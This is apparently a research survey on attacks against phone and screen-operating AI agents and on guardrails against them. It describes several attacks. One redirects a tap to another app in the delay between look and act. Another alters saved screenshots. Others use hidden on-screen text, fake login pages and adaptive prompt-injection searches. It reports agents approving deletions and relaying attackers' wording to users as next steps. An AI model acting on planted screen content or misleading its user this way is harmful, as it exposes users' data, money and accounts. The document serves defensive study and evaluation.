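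Even when the agent asks the user, the question may be misleading. The Gemini attack depended entirely on the difference between what the user heard and what the software recorded. The consent-page experiment had a similar but less obvious problem. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the service rejected an approval of access, the agent told the user in its final report to approve the request as a next step, usually in the attacker's own words. If the user did so, the check might no longer help, because the approval would come from the account's owner and not from the agent.

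The agent's summary is a poor basis for a confirmation, since the model that writes it has read the attacker's text. Ordinary software could instead show the user the recipient, account or amount taken directly from the pending action. That would make it much harder to hide one request behind another, but it wouldn't help a user who can't tell that the hotel address in the booking email is false.

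## Attacks that change the screen between look and tap

Even an approval that the user fully understands can go wrong if the screen changes before the agent taps. The model takes several seconds to decide on each action, and the screen can change in that time. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes website that involves no attacker. An agent decides to click on the page, and an advertisement then loads over the same spot. A person would have seen it appear, but the agent misses it and its click opens the advertisement.

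Programmers have long known this kind of fault as "time of check to time of use". A program checks a file, for instance, and somebody swaps the file before the program opens it. In a slightly simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' definition, let $B(a, s)$ be what action $a$ applies to when the screen is in state $s$, such as the button under the tap or the price beside it. If the agent looks at time $T_o$ and acts at time $T_a$, the fault occurs when

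$$B(a, s_{T_o}) \neq B(a, s_{T_a})$$

In the hotel errand, the agent might try to tap "Save" in the calendar but hit "Send" in a mail app that has just come to the front. Still screenshots can't represent this switch. PhoneSafety, for example, ends each case before any tap happens.

### A tap that lands in another app

*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026; first published as *Zero-Permission Manipulation*) uses this delay to attack Android agents. The attacker must have his own app on the phone and an agent that is using it, which is more access than he would need to publish content. The app shows an ordinary button that fits the user's task. While the model is deciding to press it, the attacker's app brings a different app to the front, and the tap lands on whatever is in the same position there.

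A filter for planted instructions finds nothing because the agent has read nothing hostile. Android receives a tap from an agent that the user has allowed to control the phone.

The delay between look and tap averaged between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on 15 harmful actions, including sending a text message, buying something online and deleting files. Misdirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents. Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun completed all 15 actions, mobile-use 14, MobiAgent and AutoGLM 13 each, and AppAgent 10. Mobile-use and MobiAgent couldn't attempt the purchase. The paper marks each action as a success or a failure without giving the number of attempts, so these counts show which actions an attack can cause, but not how often it would succeed.

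Seven of the actions needed several steps, and for these the attack relied on the agent returning to the app it had been using. An agent that ends up in the wrong app usually tries to go back, which lets the attacker's app start again. Three of the five agents tested for this returned in every trial, and the other two returned in 45.7% of trials. Restricting an agent to a list of approved apps helped the attacker, because the agent then took the most direct way back.

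The basic attack needs none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. Against some agents, the longer attacks also use a notification, and one security scanner flagged the request to show notifications as dangerous. The label "zero-permission" therefore fits the single-tap attack better than the paper's attacks as a whole. None of the 67 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged the attacker's app.

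### A screenshot altered before the model sees it

In that attack, the screenshot is genuine but out of date. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the screenshot is already false when the model receives it. The paper studies five open-source frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each runs on a computer and controls the phone through a connection meant for software developers.

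Four of the five agents save every screenshot on the phone and fetch it 50 to 500 milliseconds later, with an average delay of about 210. This delay is far shorter than the one Qian and colleagues measured, and it comes earlier, before the model has seen the screenshot. It is still long enough for a malicious app to alter the file, and the team's app did so in 19 or 20 of 20 trials against each of the four. MobA, the fifth agent, sends the screenshot straight to the computer, so there is no saved file to alter.

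This was one of seven attacks. Three others put something on the screen: text too faint for a person to notice, text hidden behind the phone's rounded corners or camera cutout, and a false login page. Two more read what the agent types, and the last runs a command on the connected computer. Every framework was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks, and Mobile-Agent-v3 was vulnerable to all of them.

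However, "fell to" covers outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness. For hidden text and altered screenshots, the team counted an attack as successful if the model recognised the harmless content they had planted. This shows that an attacker can get a message to the model, but not that the agent would obey it. The false login page is stronger evidence, because the agents entered the user's credentials in all 100 trials.

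The attacks also need different permissions. One of the two attacks that read typed text needs none, while the others need permission to draw over other apps, use shared storage or use Android's accessibility functions. The full demonstration against AppAgent used two special permissions, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that an app could take over the computer without any.

Before publishing, first author Zidong Zhang and his team emailed the maintainers privately, but the maintainers hadn't replied when Zhang spoke to The Hacker News in July. On 17 July, The Hacker News found the weaknesses it looked for still present in the projects' current code and no published security policy for any of the five. The researchers also approached Tencent and Alibaba, but companies' procedures for such reports aren't well suited to open-source research projects. By contrast, a similar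 fault in Microsoft's agent framework led to public vulnerability numbers and a patched release.

Zhang said his team had no evidence that anyone had used the attacks outside a controlled setting. The tests didn't cover assistants built into phones, which have a different kind of access to the system.

### Faults of the model and faults of the software around it

An agent can cause harm through a model fault, in which the model chooses badly given what it saw. It can also do so through a framework fault, in which the surrounding software gives the model false information or applies a sensible decision to the wrong screen. Replacing the model may not help with framework faults.

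| What goes wrong | What the model sees | Would better judgement help? | What would address the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tap lands in another app | A genuine but outdated screen | No | Checking the screen just before the tap |
| An app alters the saved screenshot | A false picture | Partly; it could refuse a planted instruction but not detect every false detail | Sending the picture without saving it on the phone |
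| Another app reads what the agent types | Nothing unusual | No | A text channel closed to other apps |
| Planted text becomes a command on the computer | Text it is supposed to type | Partly; it could refuse to type it | Software that treats the model's text only as text |
| The agent types a password into a false page | The false page | Partly; a good copy may look identical | A sign of authenticity that apps can't imitate |

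In Qian and colleagues' tests, the agent's judgement still mattered when a misdirected tap led to a request to confirm a deletion. The agent got a new screenshot before it had to answer, and the six agents refused in 59 of 60 trials. The team then changed the attacker's app so that its earlier screen made a deletion seem like a natural next step. With this change, the agents approved the deletion in 34 of 60 trials, ranging from 3 of 10 for Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent to 10 of 10 for AutoGLM. Although the misdirected tap is a fault in the framework, approving the deletion is a fault in the model, much like the approvals that agents gave on misleading consent pages.

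Asking the model to think for longer is a poor remedy for either. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) reports an experiment that exposed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to misleading screen content and varied how much it reasoned before acting. The attack misled the agent in 43.3% of known tasks at the lowest reasoning level and 79.1% at the highest.

That experiment covered one model, and its result wasn't shown to depend on timing. But longer reasoning would presumably also delay the tap, giving an attacker more time to change the screen.

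An attacker can also exploit the two kinds of fault together. In their demonstration against AppAgent, Zhang, Xie and colleagues first used a hidden false notice to get the model to wait, which they say gave their app more time to alter the next screenshot.

### Checking the screen again before acting

The most direct way to deal with an outdated screen is to look again just before acting. Qian and colleagues did not test any defences, and the best evidence comes from desktop computers. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average delay of 6.51 seconds between look and click for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. His defence takes a fresh screenshot before each action, compares it with the earlier one, checks the list of open windows, and stops the action if something relevant has changed.

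The defence stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, and it added less than a tenth of a second to each action. Half of the attacks used small banners or dialogs that had never redirected a click even without the defence, so the other 90 are more useful evidence. Xu also used examples of the same kinds of attack to set the limits for what counts as a change.

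False alarms could be a bigger problem on a phone. Xu tested on a quiet desktop, whereas a shopping app may have moving banners and prices that update. There were no false alarms in 30 desktop trials, but the true rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 1% per action would interrupt about a quarter of errands that take 28 steps, roughly the average in MobileWorld. A phone version would have to ignore harmless changes while still catching attacks.

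A visual check can't catch a change that isn't visible. When Xu altered a web page so that a button looked the same but sent the order to an attacker, his defence stopped only 1 of 45 attempts, and that one by accident. Zhang, Xie and colleagues propose that the software also check which app is in front. This should catch a switch to another app even if the two screens look alike, but they didn't test it.

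An agent can also tie its action to a particular button rather than to a position on the screen. When Jiang and colleagues tested ten browser agents, those that worked this way often resisted changes in layout. On phones, the protection depends on how the agent carries out the tap. AppAgent and Droidrun choose from a list of screen elements but then tap the centre of the chosen one, and Qian and colleagues misdirected these agents' taps too.

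An agent may tap the right button and still do something the user hasn't authorised. In one of Jiang and colleagues' cases, the user allows a purchase up to $600, the agent sees a price of $500, and the price rises to $700 before the agent buys, while the button stays the same. All ten of the agents they tested failed on at least one kind of change.

Jiang and colleagues' own defence watches the page while the model is processing, and if anything relevant changes, it stops the action and alerts the user. They report that this substantially reduces unintended actions, but it still leaves about a tenth of a second between the last check and the click. If a phone version left the same gap, a change made at a random moment during the delays that Qian and colleagues measured would come after the check about 0.6% to 2.4% of the time. An attacker who could tell when the check runs could hit the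 gap more often.

Looking again does much less against altered screenshots, because an app that can alter the first picture can probably alter the second. Sending the picture directly, as MobA does, removes the opportunity to alter it. Open-AutoGLM avoids the attack on the connected computer by handling the model's text so that the computer can't run it as a command. Neither project has both protections. The evidence for them comes mainly from how the code works, not from repeated failed attacks, but the reasoning is simple and neither protection requires a better model.

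Some countermeasures of this general type do not work well. In *Mind the Gap* (a different paper with the same main title), Lilienthal and Hong (2025) combined three of them, including prompt rewriting and monitoring for changes, for agents that use software tools. The share of completed runs with a check-then-use fault fell only from 12% to 8%.

### Adapting to timing and position

These attackers adapt in a narrower sense than MobileProbe does. They respond to when the agent looks and acts, but they don't need to revise a payload after each failure. Qian and colleagues' basic attack, for example, contains no hostile text.

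The attack may need very little adaptation. The delays were stable enough that an attacker could measure an agent's delay beforehand and then attack without feedback. The average delays of the five agents the team timed overlap, so one preset moment could fall between look and tap for all of them. The app that alters screenshots is more responsive, because it waits for each new screenshot.

A fixed test can therefore include such attacks, provided that it runs live and the screen can change while the model is thinking. Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, changes the page on a set schedule. But a fixed test can still miss an attacker who adjusts the position of the attack. In one of Xu's attacks, a false window appeared where Claude Opus 4.6 was about to click, and it caught the click in all 45 trials. The same window caught 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-Plus's. Qwen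 avoided it only because it clicked about 5 to 20 pixels below the window's edge, and Xu expects that an attacker who moved the window would succeed almost every time.

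## Guardrails and authorisation checks for phone agents

A guardrail is a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes and allows or blocks it. It can't stop another app from redirecting a tap after the check, but it can stop an agent from doing something its user never permitted. Some guardrails look for signs of danger, and others look for a record of the user's permission.

### Rules and a model together: OS-Sentinel

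*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed rules with a model that assesses context. The rules flag changes to protected system files, words from a list of financial and security terms, and text shaped like a password, an email address or a card number. The model assesses whether the screen and the agent's action are risky. In the standard setting, either the rules or the model can raise an alarm alone.

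The team tested OS-Sentinel on MobileRisk, a set of 204 recorded phone runs, half of them unsafe. Fifty-one of the safe runs are corrected versions of unsafe ones, so a detector can't do well just by recognising risky kinds of task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judging model, OS-Sentinel classified 71.7% of whole runs correctly, compared with 60.2% for the model alone and about 50% for guessing.

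The paper gives no separate false-alarm rate, but the other figures imply one. Let $C$ be the number of unsafe runs the system caught and $F$ the number of safe runs it flagged. Since there are 102 of each kind,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C + (102 - F)}{204}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2C}{C + F + 102}$$

where $F_1$ is a standard score that falls with both misses and false alarms. With an accuracy of 71.7% and an $F_1$ of 73.0%, $C$ is about 78 and $F$ about 34. OS-Sentinel therefore missed roughly a quarter of the unsafe runs and flagged a third of the safe ones. With the other five judging models, the same calculation gives false-alarm rates of roughly 45% to 65%.

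The team accepts false alarms in order to catch more harm, since a false alarm only pauses the agent while a miss can permanently lose data. Some false alarms occur because the rules have no record of what the user requested. In one of the team's examples, a user asks the agent to clear an app's cache, and the system reports a destructive operation because the rules detect that files have changed.

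OS-Sentinel is also better suited to reviewing a run than to preventing harm. Its file check compares the phone before and after an action, so it detects a change only after it has happened. When the model judges a single step, its prompt includes the screen that follows that step. The paper reports an average delay of 66 milliseconds per check for cloud models, which is hard to reconcile with later measurements on a similar job, where even a fast cloud model took about five seconds.

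No attacker adapted to OS-Sentinel in these tests. Only six of the unsafe runs involve prompt injection, which the paper defines as hidden instructions in the user's own input. The results therefore provide very little evidence of how the system would handle a hostile email.

### A guardrail that remembers what the user allowed: MobileGrail

MobileGrail, by Zhang and colleagues, checks actions against what the user authorised. It runs on the phone, so it doesn't have to send every screen, including bank balances and private messages, to a company's servers. Running on the phone limits it to a small model with a short memory, which receives the current screen, at most three earlier steps, and written notes that carry everything else forward.

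The notes have two parts, one for what the user has authorised and one for instructions and actions that go beyond it. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to send $30 to Daniel, and the agent finds Daniel's number in WhatsApp at step 2. The guardrail records the number and its source. At step 6 the agent selects a different recipient. WhatsApp is no longer among the recent screens, but the notes still show that the new recipient's number is wrong.

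No money has moved at that point, so Zhang and colleagues separate whether an action is "unsafe" from when the guardrail should block. An action is "unsafe" only if it directly causes the violation, as the tap on "Confirm" at step 9 does here. The guardrail may block from step 6 onwards and must block at step 9. This avoids teaching the model that opening a payment app is dangerous, while still letting it intervene before step 9.

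To train the model, the team built an Android environment with 32 apps, 22 of them imitations, in which software records the effect of every action. The training data contain 21,605 steps from 2,239 runs, with explanations written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test set, MobileVeto, has 210 unsafe runs, each paired with a legitimate one that performs the same kind of operation. Most of its cases use apps absent from the training data.

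| Guardrail | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions allowed | Harmful events blocked too early | Legitimate tasks blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (cloud) | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (cloud) | 87.2% | 10.0% | 20.3% | 8.1% |
| OS-Sentinel with Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | 60.7% | 22.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail on Qwen3.5-2B | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
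| MobileGrail on LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | 58.3% | 30.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% |

(The first two columns don't always add up to 100% because a guardrail sometimes blocks a harmful action while labelling it safe.)

After training, the small Qwen model was far less likely to interrupt legitimate work, and it caught about the same share of harmful actions in unfamiliar apps as in familiar ones (76.0% and 76.7%). It still let one in five harmful actions through and interrupted almost one in six legitimate tasks. Those tasks all involve sensitive operations, so it probably interrupts everyday errands less often.

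The OS-Sentinel row needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues were testing a competing system on their own benchmark, with their own definition of a violation. They also gave the two cloud models a detailed policy with worked examples, which OS-Sentinel didn't get. Even so, the 57.1% false-alarm rate is in line with what OS-Sentinel's own results imply.

A further experiment isolated the effect of recording permission, using 35 pairs of steps in which the agent performs the same action, once with the user's authorisation and once without. A version of MobileGrail with full notes judged both steps correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 for a version without the notes on authorisation. How an action looks on the screen is often not enough to show whether the user allowed it.

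Zhang and colleagues also ran MobileGrail live on GhostEI-Bench, guarding an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3 of 110 tasks. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, because a blocked agent gets an explanation and can continue with its task. Partially successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the guardrail interrupts partway counts as partial. Full and partial successes together fell only from 25 to 21, which could easily be chance, but the attacks that succeeded went less far.

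#### The delay

The fastest version took a median of 4.7 seconds per check on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone chip, compared with 5.1 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash over the network. It caught 71.4% of harmful actions, compared with 76.2% for another version, and blocked 14.3% of the legitimate tasks. At its mean of 5.07 seconds per check, it would add about 2.4 minutes to a 28-step errand.

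The delay also gives an app several more seconds to change the screen after the agent reads it and before the agent taps, so the software would need to check the screen again after the guardrail returns its result.

#### Did anyone adapt to it?

The attacks used to build MobileGrail's data were adapted to the agent before the guardrail existed. A program used the agent's responses to earlier attacks to identify which strategies had steered it, then wrote new attacks based on those strategies. Zhang and colleagues report no test in which an attacker knew about MobileGrail and revised an attack to get past it.

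This gap matters because the guardrail reads the same screens as the agent, including any text a stranger wrote there. Keeping unauthorised instructions in a separate part of the notes should make them harder to mistake for the user's. However, a model still decides what goes in each part, and the detectors that Nasr and colleagues retested did much worse once attackers adapted to them.

### Permission as a record that the agent cannot edit

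Ordinary program code can also keep track of permissions. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that call software functions. The system keeps a graph with three kinds of entry: what the user has authorised, facts from sources the developer has chosen to trust, and consequences of the two, such as the price of a booking. Every entry has a version number and a link to whatever it depends on.

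When the agent proposes an action, the code collects two sets. $B$ holds reasons to reject it, such as a broken business rule that the user has no power to waive. $M$ holds facts or permissions that are missing. The decision is then

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } B \neq \varnothing \\ \text{look up or ask} & \text{if } B = \varnothing \text{ and } M \neq \varnothing \\ \text{allow} & \text{if } B = \varnothing \text{ and } M = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

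Wang and colleagues didn't test this on phones, but it could work there if the mail and calendar apps offered their functions to the agent directly, as apps do for Siri through App Intents. In the hotel errand, the user asks the agent to find the hotel's address and add it to tomorrow's event. This request creates permission to write that event's location. If the developer has listed booking confirmation emails as an acceptable source, the system looks up the missing address there and stores it with a version number. When the agent proposes to save the entry, the event, field and address all match, so the system allows it.

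Now suppose the agent also proposes to forward the itinerary, following the instruction in the email. The graph contains no permission to send anything, so $M$ isn't empty. The system holds the message and shows the user the recipient and the proposed content. Only a reply from the authenticated user can supply the missing permission, so the email can't, however it is worded.

The approval covers this exact message. If the agent changes the recipient, the system treats the message as a new action and checks it again. A "yes" that isn't tied to the displayed action doesn't authorise anything. Gemini's consent check seems to have lacked this safeguard when SafeBreach attacked it. If the user moves the event to Friday, only the permission for tomorrow lapses, and the address remains valid. If the address changes before the agent saves it, the earlier approval no longer counts and the system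 repeats the check.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the system on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, using three models as agents and another model to play the customer. They compared it with unguarded agents and with three other ways of checking function calls, including Progent. The completion rates below are averages over the three agents, and the last column gives totals across their 492 runs.

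| Check | Airline tasks completed | Retail tasks completed | Runs with an unsafe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 78.6% | 75 |
| AgentSpec | 61.3% | 78.6% | 41 |
| ToolGuard | 56.7% | 66.4% | 43 |
| Progent | 64.0% | 57.0% | 45 |
| Authorization Closure Graph | 72.7% | 79.0% | 8 |

These results are good, but each agent attempted each task only once, and two copies of a language model judged which changes were unsafe, with a person settling their disagreements. The tests included no attacker. The unsafe changes happened when agents misread a policy or acted without adequate permission, so the fall from 75 to 8 measures protection against mistakes.

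CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data by design. Wang and colleagues class it as a method that controls how information flows through an agent, and didn't include it in their comparison. Nasr and colleagues left systems built on the same principle out of their retest. In these systems, an email may fill in an address but can't add a step. Neither group tested CaMeL against an attacker who adapted to it, and the argument for it rests on its structure.

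### What better wording can still gain

That structural argument can be stated exactly. Suppose the attacker wants one particular action, and payload $a$ gets the agent to propose it with probability $r(a)$. Let $m(a)$ be the probability that the check then lets it through. The attack succeeds with probability

$$p(a) = r(a)\, m(a)$$

If the check is a model that reads the screen, both factors depend on the payload. An attacker can search for one that persuades the agent and that the guardrail classifies as harmless. This is harder than persuading the agent alone, but it is the same kind of search.

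If the check is program code that depends only on what the user authorised, the payload can't affect $m$. For an action outside the user's permission, $m = 0$, and so

$$\max_{a \in S}\, r(a)\, m = 0$$

for the whole set $S$ of payloads that the attacker could publish. He can rewrite his email as often as he likes, and he changes only what the agent asks for. The endpoint check on consent pages worked this way.

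Repeated attempts can still get past a guardrail that is itself a model. MobileGrail allowed 20.3% of harmful actions on average. If the agent always obeys, ten independent attempts per case could raise the share of cases where at least one attempt succeeds to anywhere up to about 90%. The exact figure depends on how evenly the misses are spread across cases, which MobileVeto's results don't show.

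However, the zero applies only to actions that the user's permission excludes. A false hotel address passes every check in the walk-through above, so for that attack $m = 1$ and the check adds no protection. The zero also holds only if nothing the attacker writes can alter the rules or count as a trusted fact. Wang and colleagues prove that their system makes a definite decision in every case, but they assume that the rules, the trusted sources and the link between the user's approval and the displayed action are all sound.

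### The rules that somebody has to write

Writing those rules takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues' rules for just one function, cancelling a shop order, require that the order belongs to the user and is still pending, and that the reason is one of two the shop accepts. The user must also approve the refund's amount and destination, and that approval can be used only once. A developer would have to write similar rules for every sensitive function in every app.

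A function call identifies its action, but a tap gives only a position on the screen, so the software has to work out what the button there will do. Zhang and colleagues didn't expect a small model to learn, app by app, which buttons act at once and which lead to a confirmation, so they chose not to penalise the model for treating an unclear button as the final one. A strict rule for taps would need the same knowledge about every app, and an app update could make it out of date.

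Screens also give software little information about who wrote each piece of text. An email address in a contact list and one in a stranger's message are both just text on the display. The element data that OS-Sentinel reads include identifiers and types, such as a text field or a button, but its paper describes no label for who wrote the text. For MobileProbe, Jin and colleagues had a person mark where other people's text normally appears in each app. Without such labels, a design like CaMeL's would probably have to treat nearly everything on the screen as untrusted, including the buttons the agent needs to navigate.

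Strict rules can reduce task success. Progent lowered the share of retail tasks completed by more than 21 percentage points, and ToolGuard lowered it by 12. The Authorization Closure Graph avoided this drop on average, but its developers had written detailed rules for just two kinds of business. Rules for a phone with dozens of apps would probably be cruder, and a crude rule either allows too much or makes the agent stop and ask.

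In a separate test, Wang and colleagues measured how the number of questions affects safe completion when permissions or facts change just before an action. The simulated user would supply at most four missing items per case. When any change cancelled all earlier permission, the system completed 37.5% of the cases safely, because it used up the four answers on things the user had already approved. When it kept the unaffected permissions but asked for every missing item, it completed 69.4% safely. When it also skipped items that followed automatically from others, it completed 91.7%. The simulated user's answers were scripted, so the test can't show whether a real person would still be reading the questions by the fourth one.

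## What the cases share and where they differ

Published attack success rates for AI agents range from near zero to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers ran the tests. The table compares the main cases, with phone agents in the first five rows.

| Case | What the attacker saw | Feedback and budget | Exposure recorded? | What counted as success | Fixed result | Adaptive result |
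|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoneSafety (Tang and colleagues) | No attacker | None | Certain; each case is the risky screen | An action that matches the unsafe reference | 7.9% to 41.5% | None |
| MobileSafetyBench (Lee and colleagues) | The format of the agent's prompt | None | No separate figure | The study counted successful defences instead | Agent defended in 6% to 30% of tasks | None |
| DIBench (Hu and colleagues), AppAgent on Qwen3-VL | The options on the screen | None; five ready-made text payloads | Certain on recorded screens | Choosing the attacker's option only when the payload is present | 7.4% to 43.7% | None |
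| MobileProbe (Jin and colleagues), Gemini agent | A full run of the same errand, with the agent's reasoning | A four-level grade after each live run; up to 15 runs | Yes | Harm found on the phone or judged from the run, or a tap on "accept" | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| *Mind the Gap*, six agents | Typical delays and button positions, measured on a reference device | None needed | The agent is already using the attacker's app | The harmful action happened | None | 10 to 15 of 15 actions, adapting only to timing and position |
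| AgentDojo retest (CAISI) | The model, and other errands to practise on | Results of practice attacks; budget not given | No figure | The agent carried out the attacker's goal | 11% | 81% |
| Seven published defences (Nasr and colleagues), Gemini 2.5 Pro | The errand and, for detectors, their confidence scores | A score for each attempt; up to 800 queries | No figure | The agent carried out the attacker's goal | 0% to 28% | 71% to 99% |
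| Email assistant (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The assistant's standing instructions | An analysis of each failure; up to 45 tries | Near certain; the errand is to read the emails | An unauthorised reply | 0.67% | 96.7% |

Four rows have both a fixed and an adaptive result, and of these, only MobileProbe's is for a phone agent. The adaptive figure is far higher in all four, but the attackers had such different advantages that the sizes of the gaps can't be compared.

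### Five ways a fixed test can understate the risk

An agent may never encounter the attack it is being tested on. Jin and colleagues measured how often this happens on phones, using software that recorded whether the payload appeared in each run. Agents missed the payload in 12.0% to 22.9% of cases when an expert chose the screen in advance, and in 3.6% to 6.0% when MobileProbe chose it from the agent's own run. The effect on a single score is modest, at most 13.3 points for Gemini, but the effect on comparisons between agents is larger. The agents' miss rates differed by about 11 points with the expert's screens and by 2.4 points with MobileProbe's. In MobileWorldSafety, about half of one weak agent's apparent advantage over Claude came from failing to reach the attack.

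Whether the payload suits the agent matters much more. At the same injection points, reused templates succeeded against Gemini 6.8% of the time, while MobileProbe's revised payloads succeeded 85.1% of the time, although some of that gap comes from MobileProbe's extra tries. Tests of agents that call software functions found similar jumps, including one from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests.

A paper's description of the attacker can hide this problem. Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who knows the agent's prompt format and can freely rewrite his text to exploit the agent, but the benchmark uses fixed payloads, so it tests a weaker attacker.

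A test that counts only one try doesn't measure how much an attacker gains by persisting. CAISI repeated the same attacks 25 times on a tool-using agent, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. None of the phone studies in the table isolates this effect. MobileProbe's 15 runs mix repetition with rewriting, so they don't show how much repetition alone would achieve. Hu and colleagues normally ran each DIBench case ten times but reported the average over runs. They could probably calculate from their existing data how often at least one of the ten runs succeeded, which would be the first such figure for phone agents.

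The labels may also depend on one reading of what the user permitted. When Tang and colleagues rescored the same phone agents' answers under a different authorisation protocol, the unsafe rate rose by 12 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. This large increase doesn't measure missed attacks, because there was no attacker. In *"Allow" to Achieve*, which also had no attacker, agents granted the same request for contacts in 15% of trials during a music task and 77% during a calendar task. A fixed test that used only the music task would have made them look much more careful.

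The increase under attack from 0.67% to 96.7% comes from the email assistant, and nobody has measured the equivalent on a phone. Fixed tests may also leave out the tasks where such an increase would matter most. Hu and colleagues made their scores more reliable by removing cases whose correct answer was ambiguous or impossible to verify, but an attacker has no reason to avoid those cases.

Finally, a test that doesn't let the screen change between the agent's decision and its tap can't detect misdirected taps, however common they would be in use. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian and colleagues misdirected single taps on all six phone agents they tested. They also report that safety measures that make an agent reason longer give the attacker more time. By Xu's measurements on a desktop computer, an attacker who changed the screen one second after the agent looked would have about five and a half seconds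 to spare on average.

According to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), researchers typically evaluate screen-operating agents as if the interface waited for the agent to act. The paper presents a test bed that separately controls when the screen changes, when the agent can see the change, when its decision becomes final and when its action arrives. An evaluator can then tell whether the agent saw the change too late or saw it in time but failed to cancel its action. Faster observation would help only in the first case.

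These five effects can't be added together, because better wording does nothing in a run where the agent misses the payload, and repeated attempts help least where the attack already works. On phones, the evidence is much stronger for exposure, payload quality and timing than for repeated attempts and unclear permission.

### Errors in the other direction

Adaptive tests can overstate the risk to an ordinary user, most obviously when the attacker has privileges that a real one would lack. MobileProbe could run the victim's agent on the victim's exact task and read its reasoning. It also had full control of the emulator, which it used to place the payloads and check the results. Jin and colleagues point out that the finished payload needs none of this access, but MobileProbe needed that access to find the payload. The attacker in Qian and colleagues' study can measure delays and button positions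 on his own phone, but he still has to get his app onto the victim's.

Researchers also tend to set the best of many tries beside a single one. MobileProbe's 85.1% allows up to 15 runs per case, while the templates' 6.8% is for one payload. If every case had been equally vulnerable and the tries independent, repeating the templates 15 times would have succeeded at least once in

$$1 - (1 - 0.068)^{15} \approx 65\%$$

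of cases. That is the upper limit for simple repetition, and the true figure could be anywhere between 6.8% and 65%. A fairer comparison would therefore leave a gap of at least 20 points, but possibly not much more.

The same problem can arise when a headline figure describes only the most vulnerable of several agents. Qian and colleagues write in their introduction that a better-prepared screen raised the rate at which agents approved confirmation requests from 0% to 100%. Across all six agents, approvals rose from 1 in 60 trials to 34 in 60, or about 57%. The 100% figure matches the result for AutoGLM, the agent that was easiest to steer.

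Some definitions of a successful attack are lenient. In MobileProbe's false-dialog cases, a single tap on "accept" counts. Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ, a defence that trains a model to resist injections, in every case they tried, but success only meant making the model print a particular phrase. DIBench's exploratory tasks are lenient in a less obvious way. Every option is acceptable, so an attack can succeed by influencing the choice even if the user still gets something that meets the request and may have lost nothing.

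Judging errors can distort results more in an adaptive test than in a fixed one. Suppose every attack fails, but the judging model misclassifies 5% of the failures as successes. A fixed test with one run per case would give a success rate of about 5%. A search that makes up to 15 tries per case and stops at the first apparent success would give $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%, if the errors are independent. The search will also tend to keep payloads that the judge misclassifies, so Nasr and colleagues' checks by hand are important.

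Program code is harder to fool than a language model, but it can also be wrong. CAISI's staff had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using them. Judges can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Jin and colleagues tested a phone version of PAIR, a rival attacker, and think it did worse than MobileProbe partly because its judge misread the state of the phone and gave the attacker poor feedback.

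### What fixed tests do better

A fixed test is better than an adaptive one for comparing how well two versions of an agent resist known attacks, because both versions face the same payloads. On the older attacks, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more resistant than its predecessor. That improvement still stands, but it didn't extend to the attacks CAISI later wrote for the new version.

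Fixed tests are also good at showing why an agent fails. In PhoneSafety's revised results, three small screen-operating models (GELab-Zero 4B, MobileAgent 3.5 and MAI-UI 8B) took the unsafe action in 67% to 70% of the cases where they should have refused a harmful request. AutoGLM 9B instead took actions that matched neither the safe reference nor the unsafe one on all 77 deceptive screens in the main analysis. The first three models need better judgement about harmful requests, while AutoGLM probably needs to get better at finding the right button before more caution could help it. An adaptive search that recorded only whether each attack worked would not distinguish between these problems.

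Fixed tests also take less computation. PhoneSafety needs 700 single answers from each model. MobileProbe averaged 7.9 live runs per case against Gemini, or about 650 runs for its 83 cases. If each run took 28 steps, roughly the average for ordinary tasks in MobileWorld, the agent would make around 18,000 decisions, not counting the work of the models that write and judge the payloads. A developer can therefore run a fixed test on every new version. A bad result is enough to reveal a problem without an adaptive search, as when reused templates succeed against GUI-Owl 34.5% of the time.

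Adaptive results for two agents are comparable only if the attackers made the same effort. Suppose two agents are equally secure, and each independent attempt against either one has a 5% chance of success in every scenario. An attacker who makes 10 attempts per scenario will succeed in about 40% of scenarios against the first agent, and one who makes 40 will succeed in about 87% against the second, so the second agent will look more than twice as vulnerable.

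Nasr and colleagues warn that their results for different defences may not be comparable, because no common test procedure exists and they followed the one in each defence's original paper. In their human competition, people found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. These counts can't rank the defences either, because they depend on how many people tried each defence and how hard they worked at it.

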